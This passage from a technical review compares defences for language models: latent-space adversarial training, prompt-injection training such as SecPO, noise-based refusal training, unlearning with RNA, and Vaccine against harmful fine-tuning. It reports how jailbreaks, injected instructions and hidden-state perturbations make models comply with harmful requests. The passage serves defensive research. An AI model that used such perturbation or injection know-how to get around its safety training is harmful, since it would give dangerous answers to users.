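Their claim that removing this direction approximates the worst perturbation has weaker support. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of equal length and ranked all 100 by their effect on the model's preference between refusing and complying. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. But the best of 99 random vectors with 4,096 entries has only about 4% of the first-order effect of a gradient step, so a direction could rank first and still be far from the worst perturbation.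 A proper test would have compared the refusal direction with a perturbation found by gradient search.

The training results are more informative. The table gives the average success rate of four text attacks (GCG, PAIR, the genetic algorithm AutoDAN, and human-written jailbreaks).

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | MMLU, Llama-3-8B | Forward/backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
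| None (original model) | 16.6% | 70.9% | 34.8% | 65.9 | 0/0 |
| Refusal training | 16.5% | 41.6% | 26.5% | 65.0 | 1/1 |
| R2D2 | 12.4% | 27.2% | not run | 64.4 | 2,566/6 |
| CAT | 9.2% | 27.0% | 12.0% | 65.0 | 11/11 |
| Targeted LAT | 9.0% | not run | not run | 63.8 | 11/11 |
| ReFAT | 7.8% | 18.4% | 9.2% | 65.2 | 1.5/1 |

The cleanest comparison is between refusal training and ReFAT, which used the same data and differed only in that ReFAT removed the refusal direction during training. The refusal data alone accounts for none of ReFAT's improvement on Llama-3, about a third on Gemma and a little over half on Mistral, and removing the refusal direction accounts for the rest.

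The gap between refusal training and CAT is harder to interpret because CAT, like R2D2, also trained on harmful answers, which the refusal-training arm did not use. This may be one reason refusal training produced no improvement on Llama-3 here but three quarters of the improvement in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, where it did use harmful answers. The two teams also used different attacks and graders.

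Adversarial training usually runs an optimiser to search for a damaging direction for each example. ReFAT uses a damaging direction without that search, and in this experiment the direction was enough. The experiment doesn't show that any direction would work. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it contains information that random noise lacks. A random vector of the same length would lie mostly outside the refusal direction, so subtracting it would leave the refusal component almost intact. An experimental arm that subtracted such a vector would have shown how much of ReFAT's benefit depends on the direction.

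The experiment favoured ReFAT in some ways. Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT's settings on a small set of attack prompts but used the default settings for CAT and R2D2, after finding that small changes often made those methods much worse. For LAT, they tested a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had already trained on different data. Yu and colleagues found almost no increase in over-refusal, but their training data included 150 examples from the benchmark they used to measure it.

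ReFAT also depends on how accurately it estimates the direction. Some GCG prompts still got through by making the model answer in Italian or in colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suggest this happened because the requests used to compute the direction were not varied enough.

### A less favourable comparison

ReFAT did much worse in experiments by Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), who proposed a rival method in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. They tested several defences on Llama-3-8B, using five attacks and two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. They measured over-refusal with harmless requests that sound harmful.

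| Training | Average attack success, HarmBench | Average attack success, AdvBench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.3% | 40.1% | 10.0% |
| Refusal training | 29.3% | 27.5% | 18.6% |
| Untargeted LAT | 25.6% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 6.1% | 19.6% | 44.6% |
| ReFAT | 22.5% | 22.1% | 29.2% |
| LATPC | 6.3% | 18.0% | 26.2% |

An inner search is not enough by itself. Untargeted LAT was slightly better than refusal training on HarmBench and worse on AdvBench, and it doubled over-refusal. Targeted LAT was much more robust on both benchmarks. Part of its advantage may come from the harmful answers it trains on, and part from refusing more in general.

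On HarmBench, most of the difference between targeted LAT and ReFAT comes from one attack, which searches at random for text to add to a fixed template. It succeeded 88.1% of the time against ReFAT and 12.9% of the time against targeted LAT. On AdvBench, it succeeded about equally often against both (65% and 67%). The two sets of requests are similar, so such a large change is a reason not to rely much on either average.

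Yi and colleagues also trained ReFAT on three other models. Averaged over the same five attacks on HarmBench, attacks succeeded less often against ReFAT than against refusal training on Gemma-7B (14.2% vs 20.1%), but more often on Mistral-7B (57.0% vs 50.8%) and Qwen2-7B (52.8% vs 49.4%). The Mistral result contradicts the large gain that Yu and colleagues found on that model. It will remain unclear how reliably ReFAT can replace a search until a team that hasn't developed its own defence repeats the comparison.

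Yi and colleagues' own method, LATPC, refines ReFAT by subtracting the refusal direction only in the entries where the difference between harmful and harmless requests varies least across pairs. When the model is in use, a second component checks each hidden state with a linear classifier. If the request seems harmless but sounds harmful, the component moves the hidden state towards those of ordinary harmless requests.

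This second component supplies much of LATPC's apparent robustness on Llama-3-8B, where it cut the random-search attack's success rate from 67.9% to 13.8%, so most of the Llama result can't be attributed to the better training perturbation. On Mistral-7B, the component raised the success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. The over-refusal figure is uncertain, because the paper gives 26.2% in its main comparison and 36.2% in the ablation.

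### Searching over embeddings and searching over text

Work on prompt injection produced a negative result for embedding perturbations. In prompt injection, the user is honest, but a document or web page that the model reads contains an attacker's instructions. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) started from an existing defence that trains on fixed injected instructions with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO teaches a model to prefer one answer to another while staying close to the original model. Here, the preferred answer ignores the injection and the other obeys it.

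The team tried to strengthen this defence on Llama-3.1-8B with a continuous search. They inserted ten extra embeddings into each injection, starting from common words such as "the" and "and", and optimised them to make the model obey the injection. They tried three positions for the embeddings, each with five and ten optimisation steps, which gave six setups.

| Training | Attack success, 5 steps | Attack success, 10 steps | MMLU-Pro, 5 steps | MMLU-Pro, 10 steps |
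|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings in random gaps | 7.0% | 4.4% | 45.3% | 40.4% |
| Embeddings between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% | 45.2% | 25.9% |
| Embeddings at the end | 4.4% | 2.2% | 46.7% | 38.9% |

None of the six setups improved on fixed text alone, which gave an attack success rate of 1.8% and an MMLU-Pro score of 46.7%. Doubling the search steps reduced attack success in all three positions but also made the model less capable. The extra steps may have moved the embeddings further as well as in a better direction, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of search quality.

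The test was too easy to settle whether the search helps. The undefended model obeyed 98.1% of the injections and the model trained on fixed text obeyed 1.8%, which left the search little room to improve on fixed text. The attacks in this test were also fixed. When attackers could revise their injections in response to the model, they beat the same defence 85% to 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues report no such test for the six continuous setups, which might have done better or worse than fixed text against attackers who adapt.

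They had more success with a search over text. For each training example, a language model proposed injections, a second one scored how well they worked on the model in training, and the best of 240 attempts went into the training data. They also changed the loss. DPO compares the model with the original one on the injected prompt, where the original tends to obey the attacker. The SecPO loss takes the original model's probabilities on the clean prompt instead. For any answer $a$, it compares the two models through

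$$r(a) = \log p(a \mid x') - \log p_0(a \mid x)$$

where $p$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_0$ is the probability under the original model, $x'$ is the injected prompt and $x$ is the clean one. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(a_+) - r(a_-)\,]\big)$$

Here $a_+$ is the answer that ignores the injection, $a_-$ is the answer that obeys it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and is unrelated to noise. For any single example, the gradient has the same direction as in DPO, but its size changes so that examples where the injection most affected the original model get more weight.

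The table gives success rates for three adaptive attacks that the team did not use in training. Genetic and TAP use language models to refine an injection over as many as 800 attempts, and PISmith trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning.

| Model and attack | DPO, fixed text | DPO, searched text | SecPO, searched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
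| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The searched text accounted for most of the difference in jailbreak resistance for Llama, but for Qwen the new loss mattered more against the Genetic attack. Average usefulness on six benchmarks stayed within about a point in every case.

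The contributions of data and search are hard to separate in the Qwen runs. Chen and colleagues ran no search against Qwen but reused the injections they had found while training Llama, so for Qwen these were simply better training data. The same injections also helped with SecOPD, a separate training method from some of the same researchers. When Chen and colleagues swapped them in and left the rest of the data unchanged, the Genetic attack's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4%. A developer may therefore need to run a text search only once, whereas a search over hidden states produces vectors specific to one model at one point in its training.

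These experiments also lack a random control. The text equivalent would be to train on one of the 240 attempts picked at random instead of the best one. That would show whether the model benefits from especially effective injections or just from more varied ones.

Emphasising difficult examples can also help without a new search. Zhang and colleagues' WARDEN keeps the perturbations from CAT or CAPO but gives each example a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. On Mistral-7B, this reduced the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10% to about 6% for CAT. On Zephyr-7B, it reduced the rate for CAPO from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model handled properly fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. WARDEN needs only the loss on each example, so it could equally be used with random perturbations.

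### Whether the theory needs a maximum

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* offers a mathematical explanation of why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks made of text. It studies a much simplified transformer without the usual nonlinear steps. The prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem, and the model has to predict the answer to one more. The attacker alters the inputs of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. After training with embedding perturbations of size $\epsilon$, the model's expected error under attack is at most

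$$O\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the bound smaller if the singular values stay the same, but training can change them by enlarging the embeddings until a perturbation of fixed size no longer matters, as Goodfellow and colleagues noticed for hidden layers.

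The bound also gives a reason to keep the singular values close together, so the paper's method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty on their variance to CAT's objective. On Vicuna-7B, ER-CAT raised the win rate from 36.7% to 65.1%, but most attacks became slightly more successful. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7% with no clear gain in robustness. The ER-CAT runs also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT. This lower weight may explain some of the differences, because changing the strength of the new penalty had little effect.

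The proof uses the worst-case perturbation only in its first step. There it replaces the maximum with a simpler upper bound, and everything afterwards concerns the model that minimises this bound. Averaging over random noise leads to the same expression. Under the paper's assumptions about the starting weights, the perturbed prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(Wx_i+\delta_i)^\top v$$

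where $W$ is the embedding matrix, $c$ is a learned number, and $v$ is a vector computed from the question. If each $\delta_i$ is independent Gaussian noise of typical length $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, its average effect on the prediction is zero, and the squared error rises on average by

$$\frac{c^2\epsilon^2\|v\|^2}{N^2 d}\sum_i y_i^2$$

The paper's upper bound amounts to the ordinary squared error plus

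$$\frac{c^2\epsilon^2\|v\|^2}{N}\sum_i y_i^2$$

apart from a constant factor on the whole loss. The two penalties differ only by a factor of $Nd$. Noise that is $\sqrt{Nd}$ times longer therefore gives the same objective, the same trained model and the same guarantee. With 100 examples and 4,096 dimensions, the noise has to be 640 times longer.

The true maximum would add a term that depends on the model's current error, as in ordinary linear regression, but the proof discards it. The theorem therefore supports perturbing embeddings, but not searching for the perturbation instead of using longer noise vectors. A real language model might not be able to read the prompt through noise of that length, although a linear model can average it out.

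## Random noise in hidden layers as a defence of its own

A model can learn to keep refusing under random noise only if the noise sometimes stops it from refusing. Otherwise the noisy examples are no harder than the clean ones, and the training amounts to plain fine-tuning. Random noise can break the refusals of safety-trained chat models, but in the experiments that measured this, the noise usually had at least half the norm of the hidden state. Two defences use random noise without an inner search for the most harmful perturbation. One aims to keep the model refusing when its hidden states are disturbed, and the other repairs a side effect of unlearning.

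### How often noise breaks refusals

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) perturbed the hidden states of 12 open models while the models answered 100 harmful requests. They tested each layer separately. On four of the models, they also compared random noise with perturbations of the same length that followed a gradient. Another language model judged the answers and counted nonsense as safe. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer from the two chat models in the comparison.

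| Model | Worst layer, random | Worst layer, gradient-guided | Any layer, random | Any layer, gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |

At Llama's most vulnerable layer, following the gradient doubled the success rate. The gap almost disappears in the last two columns, which count a request as broken if the perturbation worked at any layer. Llama has 32 layers, so each request gets 32 attempts. If noise succeeded 10% of the time at each layer, independently, 97% of requests would break at least once. Doubling the rate to 20% would raise that only to 99.9%. In practice, the same requests tend to break at several layers, so the true rates per layer must be higher than in this example, but a better perturbation can still raise the any-layer count only slightly.

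The worst-layer figures may exaggerate the gap somewhat. When Gu and colleagues repeated the Llama test with three random seeds, noise succeeded 42%, 56% and 65% of the time, and the main comparison used the lowest of these results. On the other hand, the guided perturbation came from a single gradient step, and a longer search might have done better. The guided perturbation also lost its advantage over noise when the gradient was computed from a refusal instead of a harmful answer, with its success rate falling to 49% for Llama and 28% for Qwen.

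All these rates are rough, because the judge agreed with human labels on only 79% of a sample of answers.

Gu and colleagues describe the perturbations as minor, but they are as long as the hidden state. The team gave each perturbation the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across its entries as the hidden state $h$. The squared length of a vector with $d$ entries is $d$ times the sum of its squared mean and its variance, so

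$$\|\delta\|^2 = d\,(\mu^2 + s^2) = \|h\|^2$$

If the entries average close to zero, adding noise of this length turns the hidden state by about 45 degrees. By comparison, the noise that Hua and colleagues tracked through RoBERTa was a twentieth as long as the signal. The larger noise is also added again at every token of the answer, and its effect on the output grows as the answer gets longer.

The large size of the perturbations may also explain why noise did so well relative to the gradient. Under the formula for small perturbations, a typical random vector with 4,096 entries should have 1/64 of the effect of a gradient step, yet noise succeeded at least half as often. A gradient computed at the original hidden state predicts the loss poorly that far away, and such a large perturbation probably affects many of the model's computations whatever its direction.

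Other measurements with random perturbations found far fewer failures. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested 1,000 random directions on each of 100 harmful requests that the unperturbed models refused. They chose the perturbation size to preserve general ability. For Llama-3.1-8B, the perturbation was three quarters of the typical length of a hidden state and lowered the MMLU score by less than 1%. The model gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time, with rates ranging from 0.1% for sexual content and economic harm to 13% for fraud. Qwen2.5-7B, with perturbations half as long as a typical hidden state, gave a harmful answer 3.8% of the time.

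Estimates for the same Llama model range from about 5% to 65%. Several differences in method would each lower the estimate from Korznikov and colleagues. They used shorter perturbations, fixed the layer in advance instead of reporting the worst one, and averaged over many directions. Their judge was also more reliable, with human checks confirming 94% of the answers it marked as harmful. The effect of longer perturbations varied by model. On a single request, Llama's rate reached 18% with perturbations twice as long as the hidden state, while Falcon3-7B's peaked at 3% before the model became incoherent.

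If noise breaks 4.6% of refusals, about 21 of every 22 noisy training examples still end in a refusal, and the model has little to correct. Noise with the same norm as the hidden state, added at a fragile layer, gives the model much more to learn from. Both teams found Llama-3.1-8B especially vulnerable near the middle of its 32 layers. Casper and colleagues applied their noise control at layer 4 of a different Llama model, which may therefore have been too early in the network.

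### Why noise has to be large

One possible reason is that later layers correct small disturbances. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) maps how disturbances grow or shrink around a model's hidden states. The maps show a basin around the hidden state at each token of an answer. For a harmless request, many maps also show a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. For a harmful request that the model refuses, the arrangement is reversed, with the deeper basin on the refusing side. If the layers pull a state back towards the bottom of its basin, noise too small to push it out will hardly change the answer.

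In the same experiment, moving only the first token of an answer to a harmless request into the refusal basin changed the maps for later tokens. A disturbance early in an answer may therefore have lasting effects. The maps cover individual answers, though, so they illustrate the explanation more than they establish it.

Direction also matters for perturbations that nobody designed to be harmful. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines vectors that developers add to hidden states to control a model's behaviour. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a vector meant to increase "self-awareness" raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42%. Across six models, vectors that overlapped more with the refusal direction tended to reduce safety more, and removing the overlapping part consistently reduced the harm. A random vector barely overlaps with that direction, so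 it has to be much longer to do the same harm.

Overlap with a single direction doesn't seem to explain every failure. Korznikov and colleagues also tested directions that stood for recognisable concepts, and the harmful ones had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction. The concept directions broke Llama's refusals 4.6% of the time, the same rate as random ones, although the two tests used different layers. So a direction with a clear meaning may do no more damage than noise if that meaning has little to do with refusal.

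Hidden states can also be disturbed without an attacker or a steering vector. Companies often speed up a model by computing its hidden states less exactly, which introduces small errors. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that such errors can make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests before they noticeably reduce its usefulness. Errors in the first few layers did the most damage. The paper's defence adapts DPO training to these errors. Nobody chooses the errors to be as harmful as possible, so training on typical disturbances is a more natural defence here than against a jailbreak.

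### Training on cases where noise caused failures

Gu and colleagues turned their measurements into a defence called Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT). Despite the name, it trains on random noise and uses no gradient to choose a perturbation. It works as follows:

1. The team collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which noise at a particular layer had turned a safe answer into a harmful one. They used 60% of the cases for training and kept the rest for testing.
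2. For each training case, the code adds random noise at the layer where the failure occurred. The noise is again as long as the hidden state. The optimiser then trains the model to give its original, safe answer anyway.
3. Training stops after 20 steps. With the batch settings used, that covers between 40 and 160 cases, depending on how the four GPUs shared the work.
4. The team mixes the new weights $\theta_{\text{noise}}$ with the original ones:

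$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{noise}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$, up to 0.5, that kept the model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within 5 percentage points of its starting value.

The table gives the results for the three chat models before and after LAPT. The noise column gives the average attack success rate on the test cases at the worst layer and its neighbours. HEx-PHI is another set of harmful requests, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

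| Model | $\lambda$ | Attack success under noise | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 57% → 22% | 21.4% → 18.3% | 19.7% → 16.1% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 29% → 9% | 7.4% → 1.9% | 62.8% → 15.7% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35% → 28% | 45.5% → 44.5% | 37.1% → 33.4% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

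LAPT clearly changed how the two smaller models respond to noise. The team searched for the worst layer again after training, so the weak spot had not simply moved to another layer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama improved much less, but its final weights were 90% original. The small share of trained weights also suggests that noise training harmed the model's abilities, since a larger share would presumably have lowered its CommonsenseQA score by more than the permitted 5 points. The ability scores in the table therefore show the effect of noise training after the team limited the damage, not the effect of noise training alone.

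The improvement didn't always carry over to other requests. The smallest Llama's success rate under noise fell by 35 points, but its rates on AdvBench and HEx-PHI fell by only 3 to 4 points. Qwen improved greatly on HEx-PHI. The paper doesn't state whether the team also added noise in these extra tests. It probably did, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused nearly all harmful requests without noise in the earlier experiment, but its success rate on AdvBench starts at 45.5% here.

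Two features of the main test may inflate its results. The 4,862 cases come from only 100 requests, so unless the team split the cases by request, the same requests almost certainly appear in both training and testing. The team also picked the test cases because the original model had failed on them. If the test reused the noise that had caused those failures, nearly any change to the weights would restore some refusals.

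A comparison model fine-tuned on the same safe answers for the same 20 steps, without noise and with its weights mixed in the same way, would have dealt with the second problem. Gu and colleagues didn't include one, so some or all of the gain could come from the extra practice at refusing. They didn't include an adversarially trained model either, so a recovered share can't be calculated.

They also did not test the LAPT models against gradient-guided perturbations, although they had already built that attack. This is the most important omission, because gradient-guided perturbations were the stronger attack on models without LAPT. LAPT could leave errors in directions that random noise rarely reaches, as noise training did in Ford and colleagues' image classifiers.

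LAPT is arguably partly adversarial because it trains on past failures, but it is closer to practising on difficult examples, as WARDEN does. It concentrates training on the requests and layers where noise does harm, so the model spends less time on cases it already handles. As the paper describes it, though, the noise is still random at each training case, so nothing selects its direction. Even reusing the exact vectors that had caused failures would add little. If noise succeeds 41% of the time, a successful vector has on average about 1.5% of a gradient step's first-order effect, by the same reasoning as for the worst of many random draws.

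### Repairing unlearned models with noise

Random noise is a more natural defence when the disturbance is accidental. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, studied models that had unlearned dangerous knowledge about biology and computer security. These models should still answer harmless questions, but they often fail when one happens to contain a term from the forgotten material.

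The reason is easiest to see in a method called RMU. It changes the hidden states for dangerous text and tries to preserve them for ordinary text, by minimising

$$\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z_f - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z_r - z_r^{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

Here $z_f$ and $z_r$ are the model's hidden states at one layer for dangerous and ordinary text, and $z_r^{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's hidden state for the same ordinary text. The vector $u$ is random but fixed during training, $c$ sets how far the method pushes the hidden states, and the two $\alpha$s are weights. The model learns to turn its hidden states towards $cu$ whenever words from the dangerous text appear. Those words then act like a backdoor trigger, even in a harmless question. As this comparison suggests, the model still has the knowledge and has only learned not to output it. A larger $c$ made the models more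 fragile.

Dang and colleagues propose Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), which leaves the forgetting half of the training unchanged. When the frozen original model processes ordinary text, RNA adds a Gaussian vector $\delta$, whose entries have variance $\nu$, to its hidden state at one layer. The model in training is then trained to match this noisy state. RNA needs no gradient or extra forward pass to choose the noise.

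The noise therefore enters the target that the model copies, not the model's own hidden states. This is an important difference from ordinary random-noise training. If the noise enters at the layer where RMU compares the two models, its average effect on the loss for ordinary text is

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\|z_r - (z_r^{\text{ref}} + \delta)\|^2 = \|z_r - z_r^{\text{ref}}\|^2 + d\nu$$

The added term $d\nu$ doesn't depend on the model's weights, so on average the noise doesn't change the objective or penalise sensitivity as Bishop described. Any benefit must come from the randomness of individual updates. In methods that compare the models' final outputs, the noise first passes through the remaining layers, so the model learns to copy the original model's average output under noise. That can change the objective, but it still doesn't expose the trained model to noise in its own hidden states.

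### What the theorem guarantees

Dang and colleagues support RNA with a theorem that relies on two assumptions. One is that a forgotten term in a harmless question shifts the question's hidden states by small Gaussian noise of variance $\eta$. The evidence is that the shifts looked roughly Gaussian and centred near zero along the two directions in which they varied most. Such noise does not fit well with the idea of a backdoor, since a trigger should push the hidden states towards a particular target.

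The other assumption is that RNA's final hidden states equal those of the ordinary unlearned model plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\nu$. But RNA adds noise only during training, and the finished model computes the same hidden states every time it is given the same question. The assumption can at best describe how the hidden states vary between training runs.

Under these assumptions, the theorem gives the approximate probability that a forgotten term which raises the unlearned model's loss does not raise the RNA model's loss:

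$$P \approx \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\big((1+r)\sqrt{\nu/\eta}\,\big)$$

Here $r$ is the length of the loss gradient when the question contains the forgotten term, divided by its length when the question doesn't. If the two lengths are equal and $\nu$ equals $\eta$, the probability is 35%. Making $\nu$ a hundred times larger than $\eta$ raises the probability to 48%, and it can never exceed 50%.

One would expect that limit if the term were as likely to help the RNA model as to hurt it, regardless of its effect on the other model. So the theorem describes how noise makes the two models' errors less alike. It doesn't show that the RNA model is usually unharmed, or put a bound on how much harm a forgotten term can do. The theorem also predicts that more noise will eventually stop helping. In the experiments, accuracy rose with the noise at first but then fell, because too much noise damaged the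 knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

### Results on questions with forgotten terms

The experimental evidence for RNA is stronger than the theorem. Dang and colleagues applied RNA to nine unlearning methods. They tested the models on MMLU questions in which they had replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the dangerous text. This change should not make the questions harder for a model with knowledge of the subject. The original Zephyr-7B answered 59.8% of the altered questions correctly.

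They also compared RNA with two standard ways to prevent overfitting. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training, and dropout sets a random 10% of the entries in a hidden layer to zero. The table gives accuracy on the altered questions for five of the methods. Adaptive RMU adjusts $c$ to the size of the hidden states. NPO and SimNPO make the original answers to dangerous questions less likely, and DPO trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know". KL and MSE are two ways to keep the model's ordinary outputs close to the original's.

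| Unlearning method | No addition | Weight decay | Dropout | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 47.3% | 49.7% | 49.4% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 43.3% | 39.2% | 40.4% | 56.6% |
| NPO + KL | 29.4% | 24.8% | 30.5% | 48.0% |
| DPO + MSE | 24.9% | 30.1% | 27.8% | 56.0% |
| SimNPO + KL | 33.3% | 45.4% | 34.7% | 41.9% |

Unlearning with DPO combined with MSE had reduced the model to guessing on the four-option questions, and RNA restored most of its accuracy. RNA improved all nine methods and gave the best result for seven. Weight decay did better with SimNPO combined with KL. Dropout scored higher with NPO combined with MSE, but only because it largely prevented the unlearning. The model trained with dropout still answered 51.9% of the dangerous questions correctly, compared with 54.4% for the original model.

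On average, RNA recovered about 66% of the lost accuracy for RMU and its two variants, and about 52% for the six methods that work on the model's outputs. It also helped with real exam questions on college biology and computer security, which are harmless but close to the forgotten subjects. On eight other tests of truthfulness, toxicity and reasoning, scores mostly changed by less than a point.

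Dropout also disturbs a hidden layer at random, so the comparison with it suggests that the kind of noise matters. But the team varied the amount of noise for RNA while trying only one dropout rate and one strength of weight decay, so the comparison probably favours RNA.

RNA also weakened the unlearning slightly. With all nine methods, accuracy on the dangerous questions rose by 0.5 to 3.3 points after RNA. Weaker forgetting could explain part of the improvement on harmless questions, but hardly the 31-point gain with DPO and MSE. A fairer comparison would weaken the plain unlearning until both models scored the same on the dangerous questions. RNA models also relearned forgotten knowledge faster when retrained on it, so the method could be a poor choice against an attacker who has the weights.

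Dang and colleagues deliberately limit the threat to users who include a forgotten term by accident. For these users, average performance on typical questions matters more than worst-case performance, so training on random disturbances suits the problem. Ford and colleagues similarly found that noise training did as well as adversarial training against ordinary image corruptions. An attacker who wanted to make an unlearned model fail could search for the most disruptive combination of terms. RNA's main test used a single term fixed in advance, so it shows little about how well the method would work against such an attack.

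## Resistance to later fine-tuning

The defences described so far assume that nobody changes a model's weights after its safety training. Anyone who fine-tunes the model later can undo that training. Two teams tested whether random noise protects against this as well as gradient-based perturbations do. In one comparison, noise gave no clear protection until it was strong enough to ruin the model. In the other, noise provided between a quarter and all of the benefit of gradient-based perturbations, depending on the attack.

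Many AI companies fine-tune their models on examples that customers upload. If even a small share of those examples is harmful, deliberately or by accident, the model may stop refusing harmful requests. Models trained to forget certain material are similarly vulnerable to relearning attacks, in which someone fine-tunes the model on a few samples of that material.

Experiments on fine-tuning services usually measure a harmful score and task accuracy. The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful requests that an automated moderator judges unsafe. Task accuracy is how well the model does the customer's task. A good defence lowers the harmful score without lowering task accuracy.

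### Vaccine

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) measured how far fine-tuning on a customer's data moved a model's hidden states on its original refusal examples, and found that they moved further when the data contained more harmful examples. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, changing the weights by $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W x$ to the output, which has the same effect as perturbing the hidden state. Their method, Vaccine, therefore perturbs the hidden states at every layer during the initial safety training, before any fine-tuning on customer data.

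The method finds its perturbation in one step. Write $\delta_l$ for the perturbation at layer $l$, $g_l$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output, and $\delta$ and $g$ for the vectors that join all the layers together. For small perturbations, the loss rises by about

$$\sum_l \delta_l^\top g_l = \delta^\top g \le \|\delta\|\,\|g\| \le \epsilon\|g\|$$

The rise reaches this upper limit when $\delta$ has length $\epsilon$ and points along $g$, so the best perturbation for each layer is

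$$\delta_l = \epsilon\,\frac{g_l}{\|g\|}$$

A single limit on the perturbation covers all the layers, so layers with larger gradients get larger perturbations. Each update takes one forward and backward pass to compute the gradients and another to train the model under the perturbation. This roughly doubled the time per update for Llama-2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds.

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on harmful requests paired with safe answers. They then fine-tuned it, as a customer might, on 1,000 examples, 90% from the SST-2 sentiment task and 10% harmful. After this fine-tuning, the model with plain safety training had a harmful score of 55.2% and a task accuracy of 94.4%. The table shows the results with random noise and with gradient-based perturbations.

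| Variance of random noise | Harmful score | Task accuracy | Length of gradient-based perturbation | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 53.8% | 94.4% | 0.01 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| 0.001 | 56.4% | 93.8% | 0.1 | 56.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.005 | 56.0% | 73.8% | 1 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| 0.01 | 53.6% | 69.6% | 2 | 49.0% | 93.6% |
| 0.1 | 37.2% | 56.4% | 5 | 46.2% | 92.8% |
| 1 | 16.6% | 46.6% | 10 | 44.2% | 89.0% |

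The strongest noise gave by far the lowest harmful score, but it also left the model with 46.6% accuracy on SST-2, which is no better than guessing because the task has only two labels. A model this damaged may give few harmful answers because it can't give useful answers of any kind.

Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect without noise. They took a Llama-2-7B model with no safety training and fine-tuned it on clean SST-2 data. Its harmful score was about 34%, compared with over 80% when 5% of the data was harmful. The model had learned from the clean data to answer in one word, so when asked how to make counterfeit money, it replied "counterfeit", which the moderator classified as harmless.

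Among the settings that kept the model useful, gradient-based perturbations did better than random noise. A perturbation of length 2 lowered the harmful score by 6.2 points compared with plain training and reduced accuracy by less than a point. The best noise setting lowered the harmful score by 1.4 points, or 23% of that reduction. But the noise may have had no effect, because the next noise level did worse than plain training, and with 500 test requests each score has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points.

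The experiment tested no variances between 0.001 and 0.005, a range over which accuracy fell by 20 points. A better noise setting could lie in that range, but this seems unlikely because the harmful score was about the same at both ends.

### What the random arm perturbed

The two arms may have differed in more than the direction of the perturbation. The official code for *Vaccine* adds the gradient-based perturbation to each layer's hidden states. For the random arm, Huang and colleagues write only that they add noise "to the model" in each step, as in earlier work by Neelakantan and colleagues. Neelakantan and colleagues added noise to the gradients used for weight updates, so the random arm may not have perturbed hidden states.

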